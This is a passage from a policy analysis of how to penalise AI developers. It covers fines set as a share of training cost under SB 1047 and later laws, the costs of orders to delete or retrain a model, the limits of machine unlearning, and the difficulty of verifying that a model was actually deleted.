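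The disclosure shows the risk of basing a penalty on outside estimates. If a regulator assumed 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that used 5 × 10^25, a fine based on training cost would be six times too large. The disclosure also weakens any link between K and what a model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, it would pay a smaller training-cost fine than a less efficient company for the same fault in an equally capable model.

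A company's total computing bill cannot replace an estimate of what a particular model cost to train. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $225 million training run would be about 2% of that. AI companies spend much of their money on running models for customers and on research, and the proportions change quickly. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, so the share of its computing spending that went to final training runs in 2024 may no longer hold.

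Older figures are mainly of historical interest. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and they expected the largest to pass $1 billion by 2027. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, and the most expensive run still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Both sources count the value of the owned hardware and energy used up in training, which tends to give lower figures than rental prices do.

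### How fast the cost of repeating a result falls

The cost of the most expensive run has risen while the cost of matching any given model has dropped, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to the training operations, F:

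C = k·log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way, so that only the computing differed. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k averaged 0.168, the computing needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

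At that rate, computing that cost $100 million would cost about $41 million six months later, $17 million after a year and $3 million after two years. A regulator estimating R therefore has to choose a date, and the date of the order is the sensible one because that is when the developer would start to rebuild.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate it for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the three estimates were very different. The table shows several of these rates applied to the same $100 million.

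| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | $100 million | $100 million |
| 4 times (LLaMA 2) | $25 million | $6 million |
| 6 times (central estimate) | $17 million | $3 million |
| 9 times (alternative method) | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 20 times (LLaMA 3.1) | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 50 times (top of the range) | $2 million | $40,000 |

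The alternative method tracks the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones, and it gives a range of 3 to 40 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which raises the average, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also assume that progress is equally fast for small and large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why it may not be. Many improvements help little in a small run and a lot in a large one. In his invented example, a new design cuts the compute needed by about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and by 75% in a run of 10^25. A single rate could overstate how much cheaper it has become to train a small model and understate the change for a large one.

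Recent evidence suggests that replacement cost may be falling faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict unseen text. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger runs could explain part of this, so replacement cost is not necessarily falling seven times faster. But an estimate based on data ending in 2025 could well understate how fast the cost of replacing a model trained in 2026 is falling.

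A particular developer may not get the average saving. The rate describes progress at the leading companies, and a company that is behind may not know the best methods. But companies that follow the leaders have come close to them with far less money. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which nearly matched OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Some followers save money through distillation. A developer under a deletion order might want to distil the model it has to delete, and the order would have to permit or forbid this.

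The sixfold figure also measures operations, not dollars. The dollar cost falls faster if better chips make each operation cheaper, and more slowly if a chip shortage raises rental prices.

Other costs do not follow this trend. More efficient training gives a publisher no reason to charge less for its archive, and the publisher may charge more if it knows that a regulator has ordered the developer to rebuild. The cost of human raters, safety testing and engineers' time does not fall sixfold in a year either. In the earlier invented example, a model that cost $100 million to train cost $40 million to replace after two years. If the whole $100 million had gone on computing, at the sixfold rate computing would account for only $3 million of the replacement cost, and licences, staff and testing for the other $37 million. For an older model, the regulator may learn more about R from a publisher's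 quote than from any estimate of operations.

Unlawful data complicates the estimate further. Ho and colleagues count data as part of the training method, so some of the progress they measure comes from better data. A developer that has to rebuild without an unlawful dataset may lose part of that gain.

### Who has the figures

A regulator can start with Epoch AI's public database, which covers more than 3,200 AI systems and includes estimates of computing, cost and hardware. Most of the estimates above come from Epoch AI or its researchers, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation. The developer knows how many chips each run used and for how long, but companies usually keep this secret from competitors. IT之家 reports that Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage by releasing even an upper limit.

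Stock market filings are more reliable than press reports. Denain and Wu got their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents both companies published when they went public, and hoped later listings would provide more. Anthropic has since filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But investors want to know what a whole company spends, and setting a penalty for one model requires knowing that model's share of the spending.

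A developer's suppliers also have records of what it spent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. A regulator could compare Microsoft's bills with the figures OpenAI gave it. A developer that owns its chips has no such bills, so the regulator would need its purchase records and depreciation schedule instead.

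Bills show how many chips a company used but not what it used them for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that would record each job's chip-hours, type of chip, kind of work, model and data. They designed it to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, but a regulator could also use it to add up the chip-hours of every job that contributed to a given model and see which jobs used the unlawful data. They warn that a company might mislabel its work, so the regulator would need to check the log against the supplier's bills.

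Companies already collect some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company uses its computing, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. But voluntary access has limits. The evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator would need the legal power to compel companies to hand over the records, and could promise to keep them confidential in return.

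For an order against a single model, it should ask for:

- the chip-hours, chip type and dates of every run that led to the model, including failed runs and post-training;
- the bills for rented chips, or the purchase price and expected life of owned ones;
- the experiments that the developer assigns to the model, and how it divided shared ones;
- the cost of data, raters and staff, listed separately;
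- every other model built on the same base;
- a costed plan for rebuilding the model lawfully, with current prices for computing and licences.

A developer facing a fine based on training cost has a reason to leave experiments and salaries out of its cost figures, but a reason to include them if it wants to argue that deletion would be too harsh. A regulator can limit this bias by collecting the figures before it announces which remedy it is considering.

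## Setting a fine as a percentage of training cost

California came close to adopting a training-cost fine in 2024. That August, its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so no court has applied its formula for the fine.

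### What SB 1047 would have charged

The state's attorney general could have sought the fine only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. Training a model towards a dangerous objective without proper testing could have been a violation, but copying a news archive would not in itself have been one, because the bill dealt with safety and not with rights in data.

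The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30%. It calculated that cost using average cloud prices at the time of training. It covered models trained from scratch with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, so the cap for a first violation involving such a model was always above $10 million.

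A hypothetical developer that used $250 million of computing, at cloud prices, to train a model would face a maximum fine of $25 million for its first violation and $75 million for each later one. The bill set no limit on the total, so four violations could cost as much as the training run. It also left unclear whether a violation involving a second model would count as the developer's first or a later one.

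On top of the fine, the attorney general could have recovered damages, punitive damages and legal fees from the developer, none of which depended on training cost. The California Legislature set fixed maximum fines for auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, who do not train models. A cluster operator, for example, could have been fined up to $50,000 or $100,000 for a violation and up to $10 million for a group of related violations.

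Using cloud prices gives developers that own their chips the same cap as those that rent them, for the same number of operations. In the previous section's example, 10^26 operations cost about $225 million on rented chips and $140 million on owned ones, but the cap would be $22.5 million either way. However, the bill did not explain how to convert operations into chip-hours. Depending on how efficiently the chips run, the cap for the same number of operations could range from $16 million to $37.5 million. A law that copied this formula would need to specify either the developer's actual chip-hours or a standard utilisation rate.

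### How the formula changed

The percentages stayed the same from draft to draft, while the base and the conditions changed.

| Version (2024) | Base of the fine | Violations that could lead to a fine | Shutdown or deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Any | Both allowed after harm or at imminent risk |
| July draft | Training computing at average cloud prices | Any, from 2026 | Both allowed after harm or at imminent risk |
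| As passed in August | Training computing at average cloud prices | Only those causing harm or imminent risk, from 2026 | Neither named |

In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the March formula, which was based on the "cost of developing the model". That phrase could include experiments, failed runs and data licences. On that reading, paying $6 million for a news archive would have raised the cap on a developer's first fine by $600,000, while copying the archive for free would not have raised it.

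In June, the legislature narrowed the base to the cost of computing. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, though he disliked most of that month's other major change, a new $100 million threshold. He thought that using average prices would prevent "Hollywood Accounting", the creative bookkeeping associated with film studios, so a developer could not lower its fine by understating what it had spent on training.

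The July version of the California bill would have let courts order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion, but courts could still have issued injunctions and granted "any other relief" they thought appropriate, so a judge might still have ordered a deletion.

The August amendments also limited fines to violations that caused harm or imminent risk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this change answered concerns about premature enforcement. The change would have weakened deterrence considerably. Suppose the invented developer skips a required safety plan, the attorney general has a 50% chance of proving it, and the omission has a 20% chance of causing harm or imminent risk.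 If any fine is set at the cap, the developer's expected fine is $12.5 million under the July draft but only $2.5 million under the final bill.

### The case for the formula and the objections to it

The Senate committee's analysis gives no reason for basing the fine on cost or for choosing 10% and 30%. It does explain why the bill covered only the largest models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, and that models trained with more than 10^26 operations might have dangerous abilities that no earlier model had.

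A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill equated size with risk, when a small model could be much more dangerous than a large one. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message. Both were criticising which models the bill covered, but the objection applies more strongly to the fine, because a threshold works if expensive models are usually riskier than cheap ones, while a fine set as a percentage of training cost also requires harm to rise in proportion to that cost.

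The link between a model's training cost and its danger can be weak, especially with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of GPT-4. It estimated from OpenAI's guidance that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. If the original training had cost $100 million and fine-tuning cost the same per token, those 200,000 tokens would cost about $1.50, and a 10% fine would be 15 cents.

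The caps were also low compared with the harms the bill aimed to prevent. If a violation does $500 million of damage and the chance of enforcement is 50%, the harm-based fine (harm divided by that chance) is $1 billion. The hypothetical developer's cap for a first violation is 2.5% of that. A cap of 10% of training cost would reach $1 billion only if the developer spent $10 billion on training. Damages could make up much of the difference if the victims sued successfully and the developer could pay.

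Mowshowitz pointed out that as computing became cheaper, developers could train ever stronger models without reaching the $100 million threshold. Better training methods have the same effect. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, a competitor could match the $250 million model a year later for about $42 million. The bill would not have covered the competitor's model. Even without the threshold, the cap would have been $4.2 million instead of $25 million for a model able to do the same damage.

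### What later laws use instead

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with fixed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These equal SB 1047's caps for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments, enacted in 2026, cut the caps to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

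In September 2025, California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, *SB 53*. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several concessions made to the bill's opponents, including raising the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

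The European Union's AI Act bases its largest fines on turnover. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the limit for large companies is 7% or €35 million. The act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with training data, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

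US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Under the bill, a developer that released an advanced model without going through a federal testing programme would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

None of these laws and bills bases its fines on training cost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use training compute only to decide which models they cover.

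The table applies the caps to the invented developer, which has $10 billion in annual turnover and has spent $1 billion, excluding labour, developing its $250 million model. The last column shows the most it would pay to eliminate a 20% risk of a first violation, if the chance of enforcement is 50% and courts impose the maximum.

| Law or bill | Base | First violation | Later violation | Worth paying to remove the risk |
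|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Development cost | $100 million | $300 million | $10 million |
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Training computing | $25 million | $75 million | $2.5 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Fixed | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Fixed | $1 million | $3 million | $100,000 |
| SB 53 | Fixed | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
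| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Turnover | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | Turnover | $700 million | $700 million | $70 million |

The laws punish different conduct, so the table compares the size of their penalties, not their overall strictness. The two state laws give this developer little financial reason to take care, because a $1 million fine is 0.4% of what it spent on computing for training. The threat of bad publicity or a private lawsuit may well matter more.

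### The effect on how much developers train

A fixed fine does not depend on how large a model the developer trains, but a training-cost fine makes every unit of computing more expensive. Let K be the cost of training, θ the fine as a share of that cost, p the chance of a violation and q the enforcement probability. The developer expects to pay:

K + q·p·θ·K = K(1 + q·p·θ)

With q = 0.5, p = 0.2 and θ = 10%, each dollar of computing costs the developer $1.01, so the fine works like a 1% tax on computing.

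A tax of that size would have little effect. If developers responded by using 1% less computing, they would lose capability equal to about two days of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. But the distortion grows with the fine. To reach the $1 billion harm-based fine for the $250 million model, θ would have to be 400%, and each dollar of computing would cost $1.40. A fixed fine of $1 billion would give the developer the same incentive to avoid the violation without making a larger model more expensive than a smaller one.

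A tax on scale might be desirable if larger models do more harm when they go wrong. With q = 0.5 and θ = 10%, the tax is the right size if each extra dollar of training adds five cents to the harm a violation would cause. But a harm-based fine would also rise with the harm, without requiring the legislature to guess the rate in advance.

The fines in SB 1047 were maximums, so a court could set a lower one. If a violation by the hypothetical developer did $2 million of harm, a court using the harm-based formula would set the fine at $4 million. That is well below the $25 million cap, so training a larger model would not raise the fine. The cap matters only when the harm is large, and then it keeps the fine too low and makes it depend on the model's scale.

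The $100 million threshold could have affected developers more than the percentage did. At the same probabilities, a developer whose training cost rose from just under $100 million to just over it would have faced an expected fine of $1 million, plus the cost of annual audits and the bill's other duties. Some developers would probably have kept their training costs just below the threshold.

### Ways to make the base smaller

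Developers could also reduce the fine without spending less on training. One that planned a $250 million general model could instead train three specialised models for about $83 million each, and SB 1047 would have covered none of them. Splitting a model into smaller ones that are still above the threshold could lower or raise the maximum fine. Two $300 million models have a first-violation cap of $30 million each, compared with $60 million for a single $600 million model. But if both contain the same fault, and the second counts as a later violation, the caps add up to $120 million.

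A developer might divide one model's training into stages and call the later ones fine-tuning. SB 53 makes this harder by counting the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as in the original run, toward the threshold at which a model is covered.

Building on another company's model would have saved more. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. At $225 million per 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $68 million. A company below either limit had none of a developer's duties. For a company that met both, the fine might have been capped at 10% of its own $68 million or 10% of the combined cost of the original training and the fine-tuning, because the bill did not specify whose computing counted. Calvin expected ordinary legal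 principles to stop companies from coordinating several small fine-tuning runs to avoid the limit.

The limit changed during drafting. In June the California Legislature moved responsibility to the company doing the fine-tuning if that work took more than 25% of the computing used to train the original model. The Assembly committee also found that, under this draft, a developer could copy its own model to different hardware and argue that the copy was exempt as a "derivative". The committee closed this gap by making developers responsible for both models and derivatives.

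Distillation is another way to produce a capable model with little computing. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a covered one if the computing cost more than $5 million. That brought more models under the law, but a fine of 10% of training cost would still be only $600,000 for a $6 million distilled model, however capable it was.

A developer can also move spending from training a model to running it. Some models give better answers when they do more computing on each question, and SB 1047 did not count that computing. It also left out researchers' salaries and data, so a developer that replaced some computing with better methods would have lowered the cap on its fine. This may be harmless or even improve efficiency, but it doesn't make the model safer.

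The simplest way for a developer to reduce the fine is to understate its training cost. Hiding $50 million of computing would cut a fine set at 10% of that cost by $5 million. Standard cloud prices make it hard for the developer to lie about the price it paid for computing, but it can still lie about how much it used.

SB 1047 addressed one kind of avoidance, which the Senate committee called "corporate shell games". A court could have made related companies pay jointly if they had arranged their structure to escape liability and this would have prevented the state from collecting. Joint liability would not have raised a fine that was low because the model had been cheap to train.

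### The parallel with antitrust fines

Antitrust authorities have long based fines on the sales a cartel affected, which are easy to measure. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) shows that this can lead a cartel to set even higher prices.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cartel sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $40 to make. Without a fine, it earns the most by charging $70 and selling 30 units. Now suppose it expects to lose 10% of its revenue in fines. It keeps $0.90 of each dollar of sales but still pays the full $40 to make each unit, so it maximises:

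(0.9P − 40)(100 − P)

The cartel's most profitable price is now about $72.20, at which it sells about 28 units. Selling less reduces the revenue on which the authority calculates the fine. If the fine is too small to break up the cartel, customers pay more than they would with no fine. A fine of 10% of the cartel's profit would leave the price at $70, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes the 90% the cartel keeps.

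A training-cost fine similarly gives developers a reason to use less computing, which reduces the amount on which the fine is calculated. Revenue-based fines also fall harder on companies with thin profit margins, much as training-cost fines fall harder on inefficient developers.

Bageri and colleagues find that capping fines at a share of a company's total sales creates a further distortion, because the cap is higher for a diversified company than for a specialised one. The EU AI Act caps fines this way. A company with $400 billion in sales, most of it unrelated to AI, faces a cap of $12 billion for a fault in a general-purpose model. The invented developer, with $10 billion in sales, faces a cap of $300 million for the same fault.

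The parallel with cartels fails in two important ways. A cartel knows it is breaking the law when it sets its price, while a developer usually chooses the size of a model before anyone knows whether it will have a fault. If a violation were certain, the 10% fine in the earlier example would add five cents to each dollar of computing instead of one. A cartel also harms its customers by selling too little, so a fine that makes it sell even less adds to the harm. Training a smaller model does not necessarily increase the harm from a fault and may reduce it.

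A cartel can change its price every day, so a revenue-based fine keeps influencing its pricing for as long as it operates. Training cost, by contrast, is fixed once training ends, so a fine based on it doesn't push up the price of the finished model, which is an advantage over a revenue-based fine. But the cap is the same whether the developer releases a doubtful model to a thousand users or a hundred million, so the size of the fine gives the developer no reason to start with a small release.

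## Pricing an order to delete or retrain a model

A fine costs the developer the sum it has to pay. An order to delete a model has no stated price, so a regulator that wants to compare the two must estimate what the developer would lose. After deletion, the developer either gives up the model's remaining value (V) or pays the replacement cost (R) and also loses some profit (D) while it rebuilds. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so its loss is:

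L = min(V, R + D)

The sunk training cost (K) is not in the formula. It matters only as evidence of what V was at launch, since a company will not normally spend $200 million on a model unless it expects to earn at least that much from it.

### Three invented cases

A start-up spent $2 million training a face-recognition model on photographs it had no right to use. Rebuilding the model would cost $3.3 million, more than the original, because the start-up would have to pay for lawful photographs. It would also lose $1.5 million in profit during the rebuild. The start-up would still rebuild, because it expects the model to earn another $20 million, so an order to delete the model would cost it $4.8 million.

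A large laboratory has a year-old model that cost $200 million to train. If nearly all of that went on computing, the laboratory could now rebuild the model for $33 million, because the computing needed falls sixfold each year. The model earns $50 million a month, and the laboratory expects to sell it for ten more months, so V is $500 million. A rebuild would take six of those months, so D is $300 million. Deletion therefore costs the laboratory $333 million.

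Now suppose the order arrives after the laboratory has launched a successor and most customers have moved to it. The old model would earn only another $5 million, so the laboratory does not rebuild it, and deletion costs the laboratory those earnings.

The table compares these losses with a fine of 10% of training cost and with the harm-based fine, H/q. The harm, H, is $1 million for the start-up and $10 million for the laboratory. The enforcement probability, q, is 25% for both.

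| Case | Training cost (K) | Fine of 10% of K | Harm-based fine (H/q) | Loss from deletion (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $2 million | $200,000 | $4 million | $4.8 million |
| Laboratory, before the successor | $200 million | $20 million | $40 million | $333 million |
| Laboratory, after the successor | $200 million | $20 million | $40 million | $5 million |

For the start-up, deletion costs about as much as the harm-based fine, but only by coincidence. If the photographs had done $100,000 of harm, the right fine would have been $400,000, but deletion would still have cost $4.8 million. For the laboratory, deletion costs about eight times the right fine before the successor model arrives and about an eighth of it afterwards, although the violation is the same.

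The 10% fine is too low in every row. It is half the harm-based fine for the laboratory and a twentieth of it for the start-up. But it does not depend on when the order arrives. At either date, the right fine would be 20% of training cost for the laboratory and 200% for the start-up.

The formula assumes the developer can raise the money to rebuild. If the start-up's investors refuse to put in another $3.3 million after a regulator has acted against it, the start-up loses the whole $20 million, five times the harm-based fine.

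A deletion order takes everything a company expected from a model only if rebuilding is not worthwhile or the order also bars the company from building another model. After rebuilding, the start-up still has $15.2 million of the $20 million it expected, and it can treat the $4.8 million loss as a cost of doing business. This weakens the usual argument for deletion, which is that a company may treat even a very large fine as a cost of doing business but cannot buy its way out of losing the model. Straub (2023) sets out that argument in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, though he opposes deletion for other reasons.

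### Why the date of the order matters so much

Lost sales make up 90% of the laboratory's $333 million loss, so the length of the gap matters far more than the cost of the new training run. If the court let the laboratory keep selling the old model until the replacement was ready, the loss would fall to $33 million, slightly less than the harm-based fine. Four days without a model would raise it to $40 million. Delaying deletion in this way suits a violation whose harm is mostly in the past, such as an unpaid licence fee, but is much less suitable for a model that reveals private information, because the harm would continue for six more months.

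A developer with a lawful older version can sell that version during the rebuild. OpenAI, for example, went back to the previous GPT-4o within about a day. But some customers who leave during the gap may never return. If every customer left for good, the developer would have no reason to rebuild, and its loss would be the full $500 million.

A deletion order also gives developers a strong reason to stall. If the laboratory can delay the order until the model's successor is out, its loss falls from $333 million to $5 million, so it would pay up to $328 million in legal fees for the delay. Postponing a fine, by contrast, saves only the interest. A court could weaken the incentive to stall by making the developer hand over what the model earned during the delay.

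When the laboratory decides whether to pay for data, it does not know when an order might arrive. If it thinks the two dates are equally likely, it expects deletion to cost $169 million, about four times the harm-based fine. If it sees a 90% chance that the order will come too late to matter, it expects a cost of about $38 million, which is nearly the right deterrent. To rely on such an average, a regulator would need to know how long its cases take and how long models stay in use.

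### What a retraining order costs under different methods

Complying with a retraining order can cost as much as completely rebuilding the model or as little as a few days of engineers' time, depending on the method the court accepts.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Achille and colleagues point out that a developer can restart from the last checkpoint saved before it trained the model on the unlawful data. The laboratory would then repeat part of a $200 million run with year-old methods, while a fresh start with current methods costs $33 million. If computing prices have not changed, restarting from the checkpoint is cheaper only when the data first appeared in about the last sixth of the run. A developer with doubts about a dataset could therefore train on it last, though it will often not know in advance which data will cause trouble.

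A developer that trains separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data can drop the affected part at once, which reduces D as well as R. The other parts stay the same, so customers' products are less likely to break. But such models make more errors, answer more slowly and need more storage, and the developer bears these drawbacks even if no order ever comes.

Suppose the laboratory sees a 20% chance that its data contains something unlawful. If the chance of enforcement is 25%, it has a 5% chance of losing $333 million, an expected loss of about $17 million. Even a design that removed this risk completely would be worthwhile only if it cut the model's $500 million profit by less than 3.3%. Training a single part of the model on all of one publisher's articles would make them easy to drop, but Achille and colleagues warn that a part trained on such uniform material would be biased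 towards it, and that combining many such parts could make the whole model much worse.

Differential privacy is another precaution. The developer adds noise during training, which mathematically guarantees that no small portion of the data can have more than a negligible effect on the model. But the noise lowers the model's quality, and the guarantee does not cover a large archive.

Unlearning starts from the finished model. Many methods estimate how the unlawful data shifted the weights and then reverse the shift. For large models the estimate is imprecise, so some methods also add noise to the weights to hide any remaining traces of the data. A faster estimate needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Other methods train the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

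A filter blocks certain requests or answers without changing the model. Wilf-Townsend notes that filters and further training can deal with the most common ways of producing an unwanted output, but a determined user may still get that output. He suggests that courts may have to accept imperfect compliance.

If unlearning costs the laboratory $1 million and does not interrupt sales, an order to unlearn is a $1 million penalty. With a 25% chance of enforcement, the laboratory would expect to lose $250,000 for $10 million of harm. *Position* (2026) warns that such a manageable penalty creates moral hazard, and also argues that later removal cannot cure unlawful training.

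The regulator can add a fine to make up the difference:

F = H/q − L

For the laboratory, that is $40 million minus $1 million, or $39 million. The cheaper the technical remedy, the larger the fine has to be. When L is already more than H/q, as it is for the start-up, no fine is needed for deterrence.

### Whether unlearning removes the data

Tests published in 2026 suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, social insurance number and postcode. They trained a language model to memorise these details from 6,400 questions and answers, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details.

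One of these methods worked by making the correct answers extremely unlikely, so the model typically answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by looking at which letters and digits the model rated as least likely. They consider their technique simple and expect better ones to recover more. It requires the model's internal scores for every possible character, which customers normally can't see but someone who stole or bought the weights could.

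Hu and colleagues left out methods that change only the model's instructions or the way it selects words. Those methods leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can get the information back immediately.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, compared unlearned models with models never trained on the data. They trained nine small language models on made-up facts, repeating the process to give 45 test cases. In each case they also trained a matching model without the facts to be unlearned. They then produced 820 unlearned versions and tested them with questions in wording not used in training or unlearning. In 498 versions (61%), the answers still showed traces of the facts. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model never trained on those facts.

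Methods that trained a model away from the unwanted answers tended to suppress them only for the question wordings used in that training, and 77% to 87% of the model versions they produced failed the test. Methods that edited the weights more directly made the model forget the facts under other wordings too, but they also damaged knowledge it was supposed to keep.

None of these models had more than about 1.7 billion weights, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest models. Both teams also added the information to an existing model, whereas a news archive would usually be part of pre-training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests of image-and-text models for the same reason. They built a test around real-world knowledge from pre-training and included examples held back from unlearning. The unlearning methods did not generalise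 well to the held-back examples, which cast doubt on the earlier tests' conclusions.

Most unlearning methods fail even on a very simple task. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of colours and shapes, then tried 20 methods of removing any one pair while keeping the others. Only retraining from scratch worked for every pair.

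Besides taking engineers' time, unlearning can make a model worse at harmless tasks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that standard tests can miss severe damage to harmless knowledge closely related to what the developer removed, because they check subjects far from it. Removing a set of dangerous chemical recipes from a model might also make it worse at ordinary chemistry. This would lower V, and the developer might not discover the damage until customers complained.

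A court that wants the data's influence gone should therefore assume that the developer will have to retrain from scratch, unless it trained the model in separable parts. Such an order would cost the laboratory $333 million if sales stop and $33 million if they continue. Unlearning or a filter may be enough if the weights are secure and the court only wants to keep ordinary users from seeing certain outputs.

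### Copies that survive the order

A developer can avoid most of the loss by training a new model on the old one's output (distillation) before deleting the old one. If the laboratory could do this for $5 million without a gap in sales, deletion would cost it $5 million instead of $333 million. The FTC's "no bad bytes" rule would probably cover the copy, but the copy would be hard to find.

Achille and colleagues describe a similar procedure as a possible lawful remedy. One model generates artificial data that is deliberately unlike the originals, and a second model learns only from that data. In their 2023 test with photographs of flowers, the second model identified 52% correctly, compared with 96% for a model trained on the real photographs. Distillation between language models now probably loses much less performance. A court would have to decide whether such a model is a legitimate replacement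 or a disguised copy, because the developer would still benefit from the unlawful data if the artificial data preserved its value.

Copying the weights is easier still. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A partner company abroad may already have a copy. Straub doubts that the FTC could make foreign companies destroy their copies, and suggests that those companies could use the model to compete with American companies or license it back to them.

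When a developer has published its weights, deletion does little for the victims. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, where an order against Meta would not bind the people who hold the millions of copies already downloaded, or the tens of thousands of developers who have built on them. He sees arguments both ways. Deleting Meta's own copy would not stop the harm, but sparing Meta would let it benefit from having spread the model.

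A fine handles this case better because H can include irreversible harm. If the laboratory's violation would cause $10 million of harm with the weights kept private but $30 million with them published, publication would raise the harm-based fine from $40 million to $120 million. If deletion were the only penalty, a developer that expected an order could publish the weights first and then use products that other companies had built on them.

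### Checking that the developer has complied

*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on court orders that halt AI systems, notes that an outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model. Copying the weights takes little time, and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. Deletion orders therefore rely on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The article adds that an agency can develop the ability to check through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access or expertise.

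The penalty for perjury must be very large to outweigh what some developers could gain by lying. The laboratory would save $328 million by distilling its model for $5 million and hiding the copy. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty for evasion would have to be about $3.3 billion to cancel the expected gain. Criminal liability for the executives who sign the statement may deter them more than any sum the company would pay. Once the successor has launched, the laboratory has almost nothing to gain by cheating. Deletion is therefore hardest to enforce when it would cost the developer most. Fines don't have this problem, because a regulator can easily see whether a developer has paid.

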